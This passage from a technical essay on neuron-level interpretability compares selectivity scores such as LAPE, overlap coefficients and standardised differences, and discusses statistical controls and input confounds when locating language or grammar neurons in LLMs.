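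To score a neuron's selectivity, Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) first compute the mutual information between each neuron's activations and each concept, which measures how much the activations reveal about the concept. For each neuron and concept, they then find the fraction of neurons that reveal at least as much about that concept, and call the negative logarithm of this fraction the surprisal. A neuron's selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the concepts in the study.

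This formula can detect the neuron that outputs 3 or −3 on plurals, because mutual information doesn't depend on averages. But the result is relative in two ways. The surprisal compares a neuron with the other neurons, so the best one always gets the maximum, even if it detects the concept poorly. The selectivity compares a concept with the other concepts on the researcher's list, and Knauer and Rodner warn that shorter lists tend to give higher values. With only one concept on the list, any neuron with a surprisal above zero would have a selectivity of 1. Knauer and Rodner applied the score to TabPFN, a model for tables of data, using hospital records. In one task, a neuron with the maximum surprisal for transport accidents had a selectivity of only 0.30 and a p-value of 1.00, so there was no evidence of a real association.

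Researchers who look for neurons specific to a language often use language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each language, one computes the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is positive. One then divides these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and takes their entropy:

LAPE = −Σ p log p

where p is the rescaled share for each language. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The entropy is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language and highest if it is equally active in all of them, so a low score means a specific neuron.

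Rescaling removes information about how often the neuron is active. A neuron that is active on one English token in a million, and never in any other language, has an entropy of 0. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues changed the formula to favour neurons that are often active, by subtracting a multiple of the highest unscaled share.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* objects to counting only positive activations. A neuron whose activations are always positive gets the highest possible entropy, even if they are around 1 in English and around 5 in French. A neuron's negative activations may also distinguish one language from the others. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) reports evidence that negative values carry grammatical information. In several language models, the study selected a few neurons per layer that give very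 different outputs for similar inputs and blocked only their negative pre-activations. The models then did substantially worse on grammar tests, including BLiMP.

The alternative in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* compares the full distributions. For each pair of languages, it computes the overlap coefficient, which is the area that the two distributions share:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(v), p₂(v)) dv

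Here p₁ and p₂ are the densities of the activation value v in the two languages. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The method then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. If this largest overlap is below a threshold, the method assigns the neuron to the languages in the smaller group.

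In Llama-3.1-8B, this method found English neurons that the model needed to predict English text, whereas overwriting the English neurons chosen by LAPE or by Zhang and colleagues' variant made no measurable difference. It also assigned 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese to more than one language, most often Chinese and Japanese, which helps explain why a search for neurons specific to Chinese finds few that matter.

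The overlap also detects the neuron that outputs 3 or −3 on plurals. But it doesn't show which group has the higher activations, and it is 0 for any two distributions that are completely separate, however far apart they are. The paper tried other measures of the difference between distributions, and several selected nearly the same neurons. The exceptions were measures that depend on the scale of the activations, such as the Wasserstein distance, so the choice between raw and standardised differences applies here too.

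The scores below are for neurons A and B, assuming bell-curve distributions and equal numbers of singular and plural nouns. For LAPE, singular and plural replace the two languages.

| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference of averages | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Standardised difference | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Welch's t, 100 nouns per group | 35.4 | 3.5 | 0 |
| ROC area | 0.9998 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
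| IoU, cut-off at the median | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| LAPE, in bits (lower is more specific) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Overlap (lower is more specific) | 0.01 | 0.80 | 1 |

B ranks above A only on the raw difference, but the two neurons have nearly the same LAPE because A is positive on about half of the singular nouns as well as nearly all the plural ones. Adding 10 to every activation would bring LAPE to about 1 bit for both neurons and reverse their order on the class selectivity index. The other six scores would stay the same.

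### The minimal-pair separability score

The abstract of *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* describes a "correlation-based metric" on "paired activation vectors" but gives no formula. The vectors presumably hold a neuron's activations on the acceptable sentences and on the unacceptable ones. The formula could use a correlation in at least two ways, with very different results.

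One possibility is to correlate the neuron's activations on the acceptable sentences with its activations on the unacceptable ones and subtract the result from 1. The score is near 0 when the two sets of activations closely track each other. The other possibility is to put all the activations in one list and correlate them with the label, such as 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable.

| | C, acceptable | C, unacceptable | D, acceptable | D, unacceptable |
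|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair 2 | 5.2 | 3.2 | −1 | 1 |
| Pair 3 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1 | −1 |
| Pair 4 | 5.6 | 3.6 | −1 | −1 |

Neuron C is exactly 2 higher on the acceptable sentence in every pair, and a cut-off at 4 sorts all eight sentences correctly. Because the difference is constant, its two columns have a correlation of 1, and its score, one minus the correlation, is 0. Neuron D has the same average activation on acceptable and unacceptable sentences and shows no consistent change within pairs. Its columns have a correlation of 0, so its score is 1. The first formula therefore ranks D above C, although C separates the sentences perfectly and D is useless for telling them apart. Correlation with the label ranks them correctly, with 0.98 for C and 0 for D.

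If the workshop paper uses the first formula, its layer-by-layer curves show where the activations on the two sentences of a pair are least alike. The neurons could be responding to whichever word differs, without responding consistently to acceptability. If the paper uses the second formula, the score is a standardised difference on another scale. With groups of equal size, a standardised difference d corresponds to a correlation of d/√(d² + 4), which is 0.93 for neuron A and 0.24 for neuron B. The abstract describes the score as measuring how reliably a neuron distinguishes the two sentences, which fits the second formula better.

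Even the correlation with the label ignores which sentences are paired. Suppose a neuron outputs 2, 12, 22 and 32 on the acceptable sentences and 0, 10, 20 and 30 on the unacceptable ones. It is again 2 higher in every pair, but the correlation with the label is only 0.09 because the activations vary much more between pairs. A better score would come from subtracting the activations within each pair and checking whether the differences all have the same sign. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, use such differences, though for many neurons at once. They measure how similar the change in activations is from one minimal pair to another, so a consistent shift produces a higher similarity.

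### Is a score a readout?

Computing these scores requires no training, but they are still readouts that depend on labels, and some are very close to classifiers. The ROC area is a standard way to evaluate classifiers. Harada and Hamada treat each neuron as a "scoring function that ranks inputs", which becomes a classifier once a cut-off is chosen. With neuron A and a cut-off of 0.25, the classifier is right 99.4% of the time. That cut-off depends on the labels because it is halfway between the average for plural nouns and the average for singular ones.

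The difference of averages is even closer to a probe. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, introduces mass-mean probing. This method subtracts the average activations on false statements from the average on true ones and uses the differences, one per neuron, as the weights of a linear probe. The paper calls the method "optimization-free" and finds it about as accurate as logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) lists it as a type of probe, alongside logistic regression and support vector machines.

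For a property with two values, Probeless computes the same list of differences from the same labels as mass-mean probing does. Probeless then ranks the neurons by the absolute values of their differences, while mass-mean probing uses the signed differences as weights in a sum of the activations.

*The Geometry of Truth* also describes a version that multiplies the differences by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which is the kind of probe that Wilam's score turns into. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that if the activations in each class follow a multivariate bell curve with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data arrives at this same direction, and no other rule has a higher ROC area. Under those assumptions, training and the formula give the same probe, so a score can't be safe just because it was computed without training.

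The covariance matrix matters more because it lets a probe combine neurons. In the last section's example, two neurons share most of their noise, and only the first carries number. Alone, the first has a ROC area of 0.67 and the second has 0.5. Multiplying by the inverse covariance subtracts most of the second neuron's activity from the first's, which raises the area to 0.85. A standardised difference can't remove the shared noise because it uses only each neuron's own spread, which is the diagonal of the matrix.

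The scores often select similar neurons to trained probes. Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 neurons from Probeless, a linear probe and a Gaussian probe, and in most cases Probeless and the linear probe overlapped the most. Fan and colleagues compared six ways of finding BERT's neurons for parts of speech, four of which train a classifier. They measured the overlap between two sets of top neurons as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Probeless had the highest average overlap with the other five methods, at 0.269, compared with 0.021 for randomly chosen neurons. IoU, the other method that trains no classifier, averaged 0.156. Agreement doesn't prove that a method is right, but it makes it unlikely that Probeless measures something entirely different from what a probe does.

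Using a selectivity score instead of a probe removes most of the capacity to memorise labels. A standardised difference requires only two averages and one or two spreads per neuron, whereas a probe that corrects for covariance among the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT has to estimate about 295,000 variances and covariances. If 20 words produce 20 different activations in one neuron, a cut-off can divide them into "plural" and "singular" in only 40 ways, counting both directions. A linear probe on all 768 neurons can usually reproduce any of the roughly one million possible labellings, including random ones.

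Selectivity scores still depend on labels. They also lack a held-out test, which is standard for probes, if researchers use the same inputs to choose a neuron and to describe it. Harada and Hamada tested their trained probes on statements left out of training, but they define average precision over all 60 statements.

Searching over many neurons also restores some of the flexibility that each one lacks. Each neuron can divide 20 words in up to 40 ways, so OpenCoder's 147,456 neurons give up to 5.9 million divisions, counting repeats, which is more than the roughly one million distinct divisions that exist.

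## Ruling out chance and selection

Choosing the highest-scoring neurons is a way of fitting the labels, just as training a probe is. When the neurons have no real relationship to the labels, the top scores depend mostly on how many neurons the researcher searched and how many inputs went into each score.

### How high a score can get by chance

Suppose a researcher scores all 147,456 neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B on 50 plural and 50 singular nouns, and none of the neurons distinguishes plural from singular. Each neuron's Welch's t then roughly follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, called the null distribution. A t beyond ±4.5 occurs about 7 times in a million, so we would expect about one among 147,456 independent neurons. The largest absolute t among them would average about 4.6.

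Multiplying t by √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs per class, turns it into a standardised difference. The table gives the absolute standardised differences that arise when there is no real effect.

| | 50 nouns per class | 500 nouns per class |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all neurons | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Average over the top 1% | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Largest of 147,456 | 0.92 | 0.29 |

With 50 nouns per class, a cut-off on the best neuron would seem to classify about 68% of the nouns correctly, although the neuron carries no information about number. (The table uses the normal approximation. The exact distribution of t has fatter tails at this sample size, which raises the largest value to about 4.9.)

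A neuron that does distinguish the classes can score lower than many unrelated neurons. Neuron B from the last section has a true standardised difference of 0.5, which gives it a t of about 2.5 with 50 nouns per class. About 1,800 unrelated neurons would score higher by chance. With 500 nouns per class, its t is about 7.9, well above what chance would produce.

The calculation assumes that the neurons are independent, but real neurons are correlated. If the 147,456 neurons behaved like 10,000 independent ones, the largest t would average about 4.0, and with 1,000 it would be about 3.4. Correlation therefore lowers the maximum, but only slowly. It also makes false positives occur in groups. When an unrelated neuron matches the labels by chance, the neurons correlated with it do too, so forty high-scoring neurons in the same layer may all result from one chance match.

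Repeated words have the opposite effect, and it can be much larger. Suppose the 500 plural and 500 singular inputs each consist of 50 sentences for each of 10 nouns. If half of a neuron's variance depends on the noun, the 1,000 sentences are closer to 20 independent inputs than to 1,000, and the variance of each average is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5 times what the formula for t assumes. The null distribution of t is then about five times as wide, and the largest t expected by chance would be above 20.

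### Layer curves that never reach zero

Researchers often average the scores in each layer and plot the result against depth, as the workshop paper on Qwen3 does. If the scores are absolute values, the curve stays above zero even when there is nothing to find, because positive and negative accidents can't cancel out. For a correlation with the label over n inputs, the average absolute value under the null is about

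√(2 / (π(n − 1)))

which is 0.08 for 100 inputs and 0.025 for 1,000. A curve for syntax based on 100 sentences would therefore lie above a curve for meaning based on 1,000 at every layer, even if the model represented neither.

This floor can also account for most of a curve's height. If 5% of a layer's neurons have a true correlation of 0.3 with the label and the rest have none, the layer's average absolute correlation over 100 inputs is about 0.09, compared with 0.08 for a layer with no such neurons.

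The floor also varies slightly between layers. If the thousands of neurons in a layer were independent, their average would hardly vary by chance, but if they were correlated enough to behave like only 20 independent neurons, its standard deviation with 100 inputs would be about 0.014, which is larger than the effect in the example. Neighbouring layers also process similar information, so a chance rise can extend over several layers and look like a smooth peak. To interpret a peak, a researcher needs to know what the curve looks like with meaningless labels.

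### Choosing on one half, scoring on the other

The simplest remedy is to choose the neurons on one half of the inputs and score them on the other half. With 100 nouns per class, each half has 50 from each class. The best unrelated neuron scores about 0.92 on the half used to choose it, but its expected difference on the other half is zero. If the researcher picks Neuron B in advance, its expected difference is 0.5 on both halves.

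A neuron chosen for its high score on one half of the data will probably score lower on the other half, even if its selectivity is real. It is more likely to be chosen when noise raises its score, and that noise doesn't carry over to the second half. The second score is therefore the one to report. Researchers who want to use all the data can repeat the process with the halves swapped and average the two results.

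The halves shouldn't share words. If "keys" occurs in both, a neuron that responds only to that word will pass the test. Putting all the sentences that contain a given noun in the same half prevents this.

### Shuffling the labels

Splitting the data gives an honest score for the chosen neurons, but it doesn't tell the researcher what the whole search would find by chance. To learn that, one can shuffle the labels, repeat the entire procedure and record its result, then do this many times. If the study reports its best neuron, each shuffle should yield the best neuron under those labels. If the study also picks the best layer or tries several formulas, the shuffled runs must do so as well. The p-value is

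p = (1 + number of shuffles that do at least as well as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

A common mistake is to choose a neuron using the real labels and then shuffle the labels for that neuron alone. Among 147,456 neurons unrelated to the labels, the best has a t of about 4.6, which a single such neuron reaches about four times in a million. A thousand shuffles would probably never match it, so the researcher would report p ≈ 0.001 for an unrelated neuron.

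Shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure doesn't require the neurons to be independent, because each input keeps all its activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper that argues for stricter statistics in the field, points out that as few as 20 shuffles can give a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21. Most studies can reuse the activations they have already recorded. Wilam applies a stricter test and interprets a set of scores only if it beats two such nulls.

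Researchers have to shuffle labels in a way that matches how the inputs were made. If nouns repeat across sentences, each noun should get one random label that stays the same in every sentence. Hewitt and Liang assign labels this way in their control task for probes, so the same control is also the right null for a selectivity score. For minimal pairs, researchers should randomly swap "acceptable" and "unacceptable" within each pair, so that every shuffled contrast still compares two nearly identical sentences.

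### Correcting for the number of neurons

A multiple-comparison correction does a similar job with a formula. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found "active" regions because it tested many regions without correction. The paper runs a similar test on a BERT with random weights. It correlates combinations of the model's activations on 300 IMDb sentences with whether each sentence is positive or negative, and many of the correlations have p < 0.05. According to the paper, a standard correction should remove them, but this is the easy case because random networks also produce some effects that are too large to be chance.

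The strictest common correction is Bonferroni, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the risk of even one false positive at 5% across OpenCoder's 147,456 neurons requires a p-value below 0.05/147,456, or about 3.4 in ten million, for each neuron. That corresponds to an absolute t above 5.1, or a standardised difference of about 1.0 with 50 inputs per class and 0.32 with 500. The correction still limits false positives when neurons are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary.

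The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the neurons selected. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests, and divides the result by the p-value's position in the list. If 1,000 neurons pass at the 5% level, the cut-off is roughly an absolute t of 3.6, and up to about 50 of them may be false positives. The method is better suited to selecting a population of neurons than to identifying a single one.

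*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) applies the method to 72 labels. For each label, it compares the effect of altering the selected neurons with the effect of altering five random sets of the same size. Before correction, the difference was significant for 43 labels, and the largest p-value among these was 0.035. The correction, which accounts for the number of labels tested, multiplies that value by 72/43, giving just under 0.06. No other label lost significance.

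Comparing neurons with one another can't replace comparing them with a null distribution. Knauer and Rodner calculate one of their p-values as the share of neurons that are at least as informative about a concept as the neuron being tested. The best of N neurons therefore gets a p-value of 1/N, which becomes 1 after correcting for N tests. They combine this p-value with a second one, which tests whether the neuron is more selective for the concept than for the others on the list. The formulas assume that scores are independent across neurons and across concepts, which is unlikely when neurons' activity is correlated.

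A threshold can also be set from the null scores, but a percentile is more reliable than the maximum. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) scores attention heads, not neurons, for how strongly they attend to the position that helps continue a repeated sequence. For the null, it scores them on a random position. Over about 140,000 training steps, the null's 99th percentile stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, while its maximum ranged from 7.3 to 767. A study that used the maximum from one run as its threshold would find very different numbers of heads at different checkpoints. By design, however, 1% of unrelated units will exceed the 99th percentile, which is harmless for a few hundred heads but means about 1,475 false positives in OpenCoder.

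### Do separate halves find the same neurons?

The last remedy is to run the search separately on two sets of inputs and report how many neurons are selected both times. If each search keeps the top 1% of neurons, two unrelated selections would share 1% of their neurons on average.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues provide the largest test of this kind. Their seven language models have 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, and BLiMP has 1,000 minimal pairs for each of the 67 phenomena. Their units are the dimensions of each layer's output, which comes to 87,040 in the Gemma model. For every unit, they took the absolute value of the activation at the last token and calculated Welch's t between acceptable and unacceptable sentences. They then kept the top 1%. (Because of the absolute value, a unit that outputs 2 on acceptable sentences and −2 on unacceptable ones gets a score of zero.)

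To test reliability, Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the pairs for each phenomenon into two halves of 500 and ran the search on both. Averaged over the seven models, the two sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. When they split the pairs into five parts of 200 instead, the overlap across all five sets was 21% to 84%. Five random selections would share almost no units, so chance can't explain these results.

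They also ran a control to test whether the procedure itself produces overlap. They took only the acceptable sentences, arbitrarily labeled half of them "unacceptable", paired them up and repeated the search on two halves. The overlap was 1.03%. When they kept the top 0.5% or 5% of units instead, it was 0.54% and 4.99%. All three results are almost exactly at chance level. The control's halves had 250 pairs instead of 500, but this hardly matters because the expected overlap of two unrelated selections doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

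A stricter version would swap the labels within the original minimal pairs, and it might give a higher overlap. Suppose only a fifth of the units change at all between the two sentences of a pair. Only those units can score well, however the labels are assigned, so the top 1% of all units would be the top 5% of that fifth. Two searches with random labels would then share about 5% of their top units, which is still far below 63%.

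Kryvosheieva and colleagues go further and argue that if the units were responding to regularities unrelated to syntax, such as the templates used to generate BLiMP, the control would also show a high overlap. It doesn't, so they conclude that the consistency "cannot be explained by trivial factors". This is right for some factors. For example, units with unusually large or variable activations might have ranked highest whatever the labels were, but the control shows that they don't.

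But the control can't detect a surface difference that accompanies acceptability. Suppose that in one phenomenon every unacceptable sentence contains "each" where the acceptable one has "a". A unit that responds to "each" will separate the two in both halves, so it will appear in both sets and raise the overlap. It won't respond in the control, because none of the acceptable sentences contains "each". Swapping labels within pairs wouldn't reveal the problem either, since "each" would then be equally common under both labels. Any shuffle breaks the link between the labels and the concept, along with the link to everything that accompanies the concept. We should therefore expect a low overlap in the control whether the units respond to grammar or to a single word.

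The split halves share this weakness because they come from the same templates, and some of the paper's other results suggest it could matter. The units for quantifiers and irregular forms are consistent within each phenomenon, but phenomena in the same category share only 2.1% of their units for quantifiers and 4.3% for irregular forms. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take this to mean that the model handles each phenomenon with its own units, but it could also mean that each set of sentences has its own cue.

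Results for grammatical agreement look more consistent. Phenomena that test agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "this key" and "these keys", share 69% of their units, and those that test subject–verb agreement share 40%. Units found with BLiMP also overlapped more than expected by chance with those found in three other collections of sentences. One of these collections had only 20 pairs per half, and the units found in its two halves overlapped even less than the collection's units overlapped with BLiMP's. A low overlap can therefore result from too few inputs.

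In another control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with one of similar length and frequency, leaving the sentence grammatical. Of the agreement units, 13.3% also responded to this change. This is somewhat less than the 15% to 23% overlap between different kinds of agreement, and the researchers infer that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. But it is also 13 times the overlap expected by chance, so some of these units respond to a change of word even when no rule has been broken.

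### Does agreement between methods show correctness?

Fan and colleagues, who ran six methods on the same data, use overlap differently. Because nobody has a list of the correct neurons, they propose counting each method's selections as votes, on the hypothesis that neurons found by many methods are more informative.

The first measure, AvgOverlap, is the average overlap from the last section. Probeless scored highest, at 0.269, which means that it shared roughly 42% of its neurons with another method on average. The second measure, NeuronVote, also considers the neurons' ranking. Each method gives its highest-ranked neuron the most points, the next one fewer, and so on. The neurons with the most points form a consensus list, and a method's score is its overlap with that list. Probeless also scored highest on this measure.

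| Method | NeuronVote in BERT |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.532 |
| Linear probe, elastic-net penalty | 0.514 |
| Linear probe, lasso penalty | 0.473 |
| IoU | 0.365 |
| Linear probe, ridge penalty | 0.362 |
| Gaussian probe | 0.169 |
| Random ranking | 0.021 |

Probeless doesn't do best just because it resembles IoU, the other method that trains no classifier. Its overlap with IoU was at most 30%, but it shared 66% of its top neurons with the elastic-net probe in BERT's first layer.

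Even so, agreement is weak evidence that the neurons are the right ones, because all the methods used the same labelled words. If a neuron lines up with those labels by chance, or responds to a spelling that goes with them, every method can find it. The random ranking in the table doesn't account for this. With groups of equal size, for example, Welch's t and the standardised difference would agree completely even on shuffled labels. A fairer baseline would run all the methods on the same shuffled labels and measure how much they still agree. Giving each method a different half of the data would be better still, because they couldn't then pick up the same chance pattern.

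Methods can also miss the same neurons. Neither Probeless nor a linear probe can use the last section's neuron that outputs 0 on singular nouns and 3 or −3 on plurals. The Gaussian probe can, because it also models how widely the activations spread for each label, and it has the lowest score of the six. Its neurons may still be wrong, particularly since it tends to memorise, but the vote would count against it even if they were right. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and that a method which finds entirely different neurons would score badly. They consider the second problem mostly theoretical if the methods are diverse enough. Three of their six are linear probes that differ only in how they penalise weights, although the ridge probe selects rather different neurons from the other two.

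Changing the measure can change the finding as well as which neurons are selected. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to English or Chinese in 17 models, using a measure that multiplies each neuron's activation by its influence on the output. Switching off the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five of the models. With another measure of importance, which language stood out and how clearly it stood out changed. The only claim that held up was that most models have some locatable language-specific structure.

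## Separating the concept from everything else in the input

Held-out inputs and shuffled labels can show that a neuron's activations differ between two sets of inputs, but not why. If every plural noun in a study ends in "s", a neuron that detects a final "s" will score as highly as one that detects plurals. A probe can learn the same shortcut during training. Computing a selectivity score involves no training, but the researcher's choice of inputs can still introduce the shortcut.

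### What varies along with the concept

The input feature most closely tied to a concept is usually the token, the word or piece of a word that the model receives. "Key" and "keys" are different tokens, so they produce different activations before the model has computed anything about grammatical number. A score that drops sharply on irregular plurals such as "mice" and "children" is one sign that the neuron is responding to word form rather than number. A stronger control keeps the token the same. "Sheep" can be singular or plural, so a neuron that separates "this sheep" from "these sheep" at the noun can't be responding to the noun's form. It could still be responding to "these", so the study also needs to test other cues, such as "one sheep" and "several sheep".

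Text that looks the same to a person can also reach the model as different tokens. In OpenCoder, the word "for" is one token at the start of an indented line and another at the start of an unindented line. Wilam found that the model's initial vectors for these two tokens are as unrelated as those of a random pair. He therefore kept a Python construct only if at least 80% of its inputs had the same token at the position where he read the activations, which left 169 of 188 constructs.

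A neuron's usual activation also depends on the token's position in the text. If a study's plural sentences are longer, a neuron that responds to late positions will seem to respond to plurals. Adding neutral text before the sentences reveals such neurons, because their scores change. Wilam tested 31 constructs this way. For the median construct, only 2.4% of the neurons were sensitive to length, compared with 49% for the "for" loop and 55% for the "with" statement. Part of the sensitivity for these two came from the method. It uses a different unit for each fifth of the prompt, and the added text often moved the construct into a later fifth. With the unit held fixed, the figures were 31% and 40%. To control for length, researchers can match the two sets of sentences by number of tokens, not just words, and read both at the same position.

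Singular and plural forms of a noun also differ in frequency, so a neuron that responds to rare words may appear to respond to number. Researchers can test for this by looking at singular nouns alone, where number doesn't vary but such a neuron will still respond more to rare words. They can then correct for it by matching the singular and plural sets on frequency. Testing within one class works equally well for length, position and anything else they can measure.

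Surprisal is harder to remove. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word or sentence, and a good model tends to give ungrammatical sentences higher surprisal. In *BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) found that the language model GPT-2 gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability in 81.5% of their minimal pairs. A neuron that tracks surprisal could therefore look like a grammar neuron for many rules. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found one unit in the Gemma model that was in the top 1% for 52 of BLiMP's 67 phenomena. It may be responding to surprisal, though its scores alone can't confirm this.

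A suitable control would compare ungrammatical sentences with grammatical ones that are equally surprising. The word-replacement control from the last section comes close. Kryvosheieva and colleagues sampled each new noun or verb from words within three characters of the original's length and within a factor of ten of its frequency. They didn't match the sentences for surprisal, and a randomly chosen noun will usually fit a sentence less well than the original. The 13% of agreement units that also responded to replacements may therefore be responding to surprisal.

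A few neurons with extreme activations can also distort a ranking. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on all 100 singular nouns and on 99 of 100 plural nouns, but 300 on the remaining one. The difference between its averages is 3, which would rank it above neuron B from the earlier example, even though it responds to only one input. Its Welch's t is only 1. If the same neurons top the lists for unrelated concepts, that is often a sign of this problem. Standardised and rank-based scores reduce it, and researchers can also remove the extreme neurons and check whether the other results hold.

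### What minimal pairs control for

BLiMP's minimal pairs remove many of these differences. Warstadt and colleagues generated them from templates, using a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item, so they share a topic, names and nearly all their words. Length is counted in vocabulary items, and "visit" and "drop by" each count as one, so paired sentences can still differ in word count. According to Warstadt and colleagues, such differences are generally random with respect to acceptability, so they should add noise rather than bias. A tokeniser can also split one verb form into more pieces than the other.

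The word that differs between the sentences is a bigger problem. BLiMP pairs "These casseroles disgust Kayla" with "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Reading both at the final full stop keeps the token the same, but by then the model has carried forward information from earlier words. A neuron may separate the sentences because it responds to "disgusts", whether or not that form is correct. Adding pairs in which "disgusts" is correct, such as "This casserole disgusts Kayla" and "This casserole disgust Kayla", solves this. If each verb form is acceptable as often as it is unacceptable, a neuron that only detects the form will score zero on average.

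BLiMP allows a similar comparison for determiners. One set of pairs changes the noun ("that chair" and "that chairs"), and another changes the determiner ("that chair" and "those chair"). Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the units for these two sets overlapped by 86%, the highest of all 2,211 pairs of phenomena. A unit that only detected "chairs" would not respond differently to two sentences with the same noun, so most of these units must be responding to something else. Surprise alone is also unlikely to explain the result, because units for determiner–noun agreement overlapped by only 8% with those for phenomena that don't involve agreement, where the unacceptable sentences should be surprising too. This is better evidence for a response to agreement than the split halves from the last section, because the inputs were changed so that detecting the noun's form would not be enough.

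Other parts of BLiMP are easier to solve without grammar. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, wrote simple rules that refer only to the order or presence of words. The rules identified the acceptable sentence 84.35% of the time on average, and every time for 14 of the 67 phenomena. For example, in four of the six sets for subject–verb agreement, the verb comes directly after its subject. The other two have a distracting noun in between, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so the rule "agree with the first noun" covers all six. In Zorro, a similar collection with a smaller vocabulary, one phenomenon can be solved by choosing the sentence that contains "more" or "fewer".

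Vázquez Martínez and colleagues say only that it is hard to rule out that language models use these rules. They were criticising BLiMP as a test of a model's choices, but the objection is at least as serious for neuron scores, because a neuron can get a high score without making the choice itself, just by responding to something that usually accompanies the acceptable sentences in this collection.

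A model that predicts each word from the previous four gives a rough idea of how much local word sequences can explain. Warstadt and colleagues found that it chose the grammatical sentence in 61.2% of pairs overall, where guessing would get 50%. On irregular forms, such as "Aaron broke the unicycle" and "Aaron broken the unicycle", it reached 79.5%, close to GPT-2's 84.1%, so a neuron that scores highly on these pairs may be responding to an unusual sequence of neighbouring words. Pairs with a distracting noun are more useful. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the nearest noun, "cabinet", would take "is", and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues note that the four-word model performs far below chance on such pairs. A neuron that scores well on them can't be relying on the nearest noun, although it could still be relying on the first.

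The templates also produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this is harmless because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability must come from the grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that implausibility could interact with the grammatical contrast, and cite evidence that it affects people's judgements. Both points apply to neurons. If implausibility adds the same amount to a neuron's activation in both sentences, subtracting one activation from the other removes it. But if a neuron responds to grammatical errors only in plausible sentences, a test that uses implausible ones will miss the response.

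Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend the LI-Adger dataset as an alternative to BLiMP. It contains 519 types of sentence from a linguistics journal and a textbook, and linguists wrote eight plausible sentences of each type by hand. These sentences are more varied and natural than BLiMP's, but eight per type are too few for a search over 100,000 neurons. It would make more sense to select neurons with BLiMP and then test them on LI-Adger.

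### Sentences against non-words

Some localizers use a much broader contrast. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) looked for "language units" using a test borrowed from neuroscientists, who use it on people. It gave language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". It compared each unit's activations at the last token and kept the top 1% of units that responded more strongly to the sentences.

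The two sets are matched for word count, but not necessarily for token count. Tokenisers usually keep common words whole and break unfamiliar strings into pieces, so a string of 12 non-words may have twice as many tokens as a 12-word sentence. Its last token then comes much later, and a unit sensitive to position will separate the two sets. AlKhamissi and colleagues report matching token counts for the equations, computer code and random characters used in a later test, but for the localizer they report matching only word counts.

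Sentences also differ from non-words in meaning, grammar, frequency and surprise. To separate some of these factors, AlKhamissi and colleagues measured the selected units' responses to four new sets of inputs: sentences, scrambled real words, grammatical sentences with invented content words, and scrambled non-words. The responses resembled those of the human language network, which responds most to sentences and least to scrambled non-words. Splitting unfamiliar words can't explain a stronger response to sentences than to scrambled real words, because both consist of familiar words. The difference could still come from surprise, since scrambled words are hard to predict.

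AlKhamissi and colleagues' localizer for reasoning about other minds has a better-matched contrast. It compares stories in which someone holds a false belief with stories in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. Both kinds describe something that misrepresents the world, but only the first involves a mind. However, each kind has only ten stories, so the two sets can easily differ in vocabulary or length by chance. They acknowledge that stimuli borrowed from neuroscience limit their method.

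### Wilam's three sets of code

Wilam's method for measuring "calibrated concept profiles" is a more systematic attempt to control the inputs. Wilam argues that researchers usually choose inputs in one of two unsatisfactory ways. If they write a few prompts from a template, everything around the concept stays fixed, so the result may hold only for that template. If they collect passages from real text, they control none of the surrounding content, so they can't describe the population or subtract whatever else appeared with the concept.

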